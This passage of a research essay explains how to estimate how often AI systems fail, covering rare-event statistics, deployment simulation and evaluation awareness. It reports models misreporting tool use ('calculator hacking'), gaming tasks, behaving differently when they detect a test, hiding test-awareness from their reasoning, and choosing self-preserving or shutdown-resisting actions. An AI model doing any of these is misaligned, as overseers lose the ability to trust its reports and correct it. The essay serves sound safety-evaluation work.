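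Now suppose the strange message makes the agent irreversibly transfer the shop's entire savings. Even without an attacker, a shop that gets a million requests a year has an almost 10% chance of being bankrupted by a customer who sends such a message by accident. The tester's single example is now a good reason to take away the agent's access to the savings. The shop loses little by doing so and doesn't need an exact estimate of the probability.

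### Who has to prove what?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers who make one normally have the burden of proof, because they are claiming that the system is safe. If their argument includes the premise that a certain failure can't happen, a single counterexample disproves it. They then have to show that the failure is rare enough, or that its consequences are limited.

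A critic who says that a system will probably cause a disaster also has to defend that probability. Shlegeris says the argument should depend on how the actions are selected. If an adversary selects them, anyone who dismisses a bad action as far-fetched has to show that it doesn't exist or that the adversary can't find it. If the selection is random, both sides should argue about the distribution.

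People therefore often disagree about the burden of proof because they disagree about which situation they are in. Someone who sees a trained model as an ordinary product will naturally ask how often it fails. Someone who thinks the model may be hiding its intentions will compare it to an opponent and won't be satisfied by a low failure rate in tests. Each is asking for the right kind of evidence, given what they believe about the model.

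They may also disagree about how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose releasing a system brings 1 unit of benefit and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. Release is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 1,000. If a disaster would do a million units of harm, the chance has to be below about one in a million. People who weigh the harm of a disaster or the benefits of an earlier release differently will set different thresholds, even if they accept the same evidence.

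The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, but the available tests can't tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of one in a million. The developers then can't release the system if they have to prove that it is safe, but they can if critics have to prove that it is dangerous. Developers can sometimes avoid this impasse by changing the system's circumstances, since it is usually easier to show that an agent has no access to the savings than to show that it would misuse them less than once in a billion requests.

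## What evidence would turn an existence claim into a forecast?

An existence proof doesn't supply all the premises needed to forecast how often a system will fail. Researchers also need to know how often dangerous inputs come up, whether the system behaves in use as it does in tests, and whether another training run would produce a similar system. They need to check whether the system satisfies the theorem's assumptions and whether today's failure rates will hold for later models. They can already measure some of this fairly well for common chatbot failures, but they have much less evidence about rare failures and hidden goals.

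### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If we set this to 5% and take logarithms, we get n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

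| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

So 10,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. With small samples the limit is very loose. In UK AISI's July 2026 hacking tests, five models took no unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in a combined 44 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the average rate of such actions could be nearly 7%.

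The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles.

Testers can also miss failures by asking each question only once, since a language model's answers are partly random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

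### Extrapolating from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test itself. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

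Their method comes from extreme-value statistics, which people also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000. The logarithm to base 10 has gone from −6 to −4, so its size falls by a third with each tenfold increase.

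| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | at least 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | at least 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | at least 6.5% | forecast |

Over a million uses, the developers should expect a query that gets the bad answer about once in 15 attempts, although even the worst query in their test usually looked safe.

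Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

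They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 on the questions where a forecast is most useful, those where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not.

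In most of the chemical and biological experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas an attacker who learns from each refusal would change the queries.

### Probabilities too small to sample

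A developer may want to estimate a probability of one in a billion without running the model billions of times. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two ways of doing this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on more than 4 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, chose events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

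The first method, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a distribution q in which the event is more common than under the original distribution p. It then weights each input x that causes the event by p(x)/q(x). Suppose each bad input is 100,000 times as likely under q as under p. If 1,000 samples contain 100 bad inputs, each counts as 1/100,000 of an input, which gives an estimated probability of one in a million under p.

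The second method extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part from every sample with the second part from every other, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the event requires unusual values in both parts, and each value has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the original samples will contain six or seven of each but probably none with both. The combinations give an estimate of the joint chance, 1 in 100 million, provided the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, which biases the estimate.

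Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds an input that causes the event. If a model misbehaved only after a secret password, the search would probably not find it. This is why Wu and Hilton are interested in the method that uses activations, even though it was less accurate in their tests.

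Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its activations (*steering*), then sample answers from it and reweight them. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models in single exchanges.

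They also found that the wording of a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. After another model rephrased the question, without trying to get round the safety training, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter. However, estimates for 30% of the rephrased questions reliably forecast the worst cases among the other 70%.

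*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's weights, so the researchers could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They break a rare event into steps. For example, if a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. They generate the prompts from random numbers with the help of a second model, and the estimates vary substantially depending on which model they use. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures are for comparing models, not for estimating how often failures happen in use.

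### Rehearsing a release

A developer with usage logs can sample from nearly the same distribution of conversations that a new model will see after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model then flags misconduct in the new replies, and the share flagged is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the forecast was.

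In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misconduct by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and did the same retrospectively for earlier models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

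On average, the simulation scored no better than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less work. It did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So the simulation seems worth the extra work mainly when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which developers can't know in advance.

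Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use other software. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the results of the agent's actions. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the imitating model the original code and records of past results raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

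The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but in the OpenAI tests this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### When a model recognises a test

A test is a biased sample if the model can tell it from real use and acts differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked it which came from tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. In 1.2–26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 also reasoned without prompting that someone was testing its alignment.

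These figures measure recognition. The size of the bias also depends on how much recognition changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it believes it is in a test and in 20% when it believes the situation is real. If it believes it is in a test in 95% of tests and 5% of real uses, then

measured rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 2%, and
rate in use = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%.

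Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise value for the 2%.

*HarvestBench* (2026) measures the effect on behaviour. AI agents play a game in which they can avoid running over animals by accepting some disadvantage to themselves. Telling a Claude Sonnet model that it was in an evaluation cut its rate of killing animals from 19% to 10%, while a Haiku model showed no significant change. Telling the models that the treatment of animals counted towards their score had a larger effect, reducing both rates to below 1%.

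The bias can also make the measured rate of bad behaviour too high. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a test because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. So we can't correct a measured rate just by assuming that the true one is higher.

One could estimate the difference by comparing runs in which the model says it is in a test with runs in which it doesn't. But those runs may differ in other ways, and a model can suspect a test without saying so, as *Beam Model Technical Report* warns. A better method is to change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write Python code in a particular style only during evaluations, then used steering to make it behave in an evaluation as if people were really using it. They could check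 the result because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, whereas with an ordinary model nobody knows the right answer in advance.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

### One training run is one draw

Even a perfect measurement of one model doesn't establish how another training run would turn out. This matters for claims about a training method and for forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet. For a developer who only wants to know about a finished model, testing that model is enough.

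The simplest check is to repeat the training with a different *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each of several models on the same data and scored how readily each copy complied with harmful requests. The largest gap was for a small Llama model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, since it was largest when the models didn't always choose their most likely words.

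The timing of a change can vary more than its final size. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests ways of stopping bad behaviour from spreading beyond the task on which a model learns it. Misalignment began at very different points in different reinforcement learning runs, but the average curves don't show this. Only one set of protective training documents worked with every seed, so a researcher who ran each set only once might have thought that several were reliable.

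The rule of three applies to training runs too. For small samples the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten clean runs. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs, which may be affordable for a small model but not for one that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Testing each model on more questions doesn't lower the limit, because the number of runs stays the same.

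*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) therefore treats each training run, not each test answer, as one observation. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to divide the ten results into two groups of five. Even if every run of one method scores worse than every run of the other, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the method made no difference) is 2/252, or 0.008. That is enough to show that the two methods differ, but five runs are too few to reveal much about a failure that happens in one run out of 50.

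Seeds are also only one source of variation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 482 runs combining five seeds with five base models, five training methods and four kinds of flaw. A design like this can show whether a result depends on the seed or on the developers' choices. The counting arguments would need a similar design that also varied the data and the reward, along with a test for scheming that a schemer couldn't simply pass.

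### Testing the theorems' premises

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent with a goal, and we can test whether a trained network behaves like one. As Turner argued, the test is whether the goal predicts new choices, and Brown and Young's maze agents passed such a test. A test of a language model would also have to vary the wording, the task and the system prompt. If the model's preferences change with each of these, it doesn't have the fixed goal that the theorems assume.

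One could measure how much an agent values later reward by letting it choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Suppose it is indifferent between one point now and two points in seven steps. Its discount factor γ then satisfies 2γ^7 = 1, so γ is about 0.91. If it discounts this way, it should also be indifferent between one point now and four points in 14 steps. The cleaning robot's best policy was to cut the wire whenever the discount factor was above about 0.76, so this agent should cut it. If it leaves the wire alone, either it isn't maximising that reward or it hasn't found the best policy. The discount factor in the training program can't replace this test, because the trained network may have learned something else.

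A test for retargetability would swap the rewards for two outcomes and check whether the agent's choice switches. Højmark and colleagues came close to this when they gave copies of o3 opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. The gap in behaviour between the copies grew during training, which fits Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture that better-trained systems are more retargetable. But the copies were choosing between finishing a task and keeping a promise. Applying the theorem to shutdown would require showing that the same model also switches when shutdown is one of the two outcomes.

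Steering could provide evidence from inside the network. If researchers found a vector that seemed to represent a goal, they could change it and see whether the model's choices shifted in the same direction across many unrelated tasks. A consistent shift would suggest that the tasks share one goal. If each task needed a different vector, the behaviour would look more like a collection of habits.

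It is easier to test whether a model does what its developers intend. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage when they tested four models in the institute's simulated AI laboratory. This is useful evidence about sabotage, but a model could have passed because it had good goals, because it had no stable goals or because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

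### When a trend supports a forecast

Forecasts about future models depend on extrapolation. Suppose a bad behaviour occurs in 1%, 2% and 4% of trials for three successive models. If each figure comes from 100 trials, there are only seven failures in total, and a constant rate would often produce differences this large. Even if the rate really is doubling, it can't keep doing so for long, because five more doublings would take it above 100%.

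A trend is more trustworthy if it covers many models, the measurement means the same thing for each, and a forecast from smaller models has already proved right for larger ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, for example, held far beyond the range of n they used to choose it. The ability to recognise tests also seems to grow steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

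By contrast, UK AISI saw no clear trend with capability in how often models tried to cheat in its hacking tests, and it thinks the details of training matter more. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, but the size of the effect differed substantially between models. Extrapolating from past models would therefore be a weak way to predict how often the next one will cheat, particularly if its developer has changed the training method.

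Training can change what a measurement means. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says it is in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. But *where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests that some later training may have taught models to leave such thoughts out of their written reasoning. If so, models could be recognising tests more often even as they mention them less.

### What each result still needs

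| Existence or majority result | What it quantifies over | Missing premise | Measurement that would supply it | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive graphs | Environments that fit the graph | The effect is large enough for training to find and exploit | Estimate the effect in real use, then train agents with effects of that size | Chatbots exploited large effects on simulated users; real users may differ |
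| Power-seeking theorems | Reward functions | Training produces these goals in similar proportions, and agents act on them | Tests of preferences, delay and retargeting across many training runs | Maze agents have fairly coherent goals, but these resemble the training goal and are not a uniform draw |
| Reward-hacking theorems | Pairs of policies | Optimisation moves from the better policy to the worse one | Track proxy and true reward as optimisation increases | Good data for simulations and reward models; human judgements are expensive |
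| No-free-lunch results | Possible targets, or explanations of a person's behaviour | The learner's assumptions roughly fit the real cases | Test predictions on new cases | Routine for ordinary prediction; behaviour alone can't settle what people want |
| Undecidability results | All programs | The system in question is one of the hard cases | Try to prove the property for that system | Works for some small or specially designed programs; exhaustive checks of large networks take too long |
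| Counting arguments | Networks that fit the training data | How likely training is to select each kind | Repeat training and test every resulting model | Often about five seeds, for visible traits; a schemer might pass the tests |
| Jailbreak theorem | Inputs | Users or attackers will find the bad input | Rare-event forecasts for users, adversarial testing for attackers | Forecasts tested up to 1,000 times the size of the sample, but not against attackers who adapt |
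| Models that researchers built or provoked to misbehave | One model or scenario | Similar models and situations are common in use | Deployment simulation | Median error of 1.5 times for chatbots; no use below 1 in 200,000 messages |
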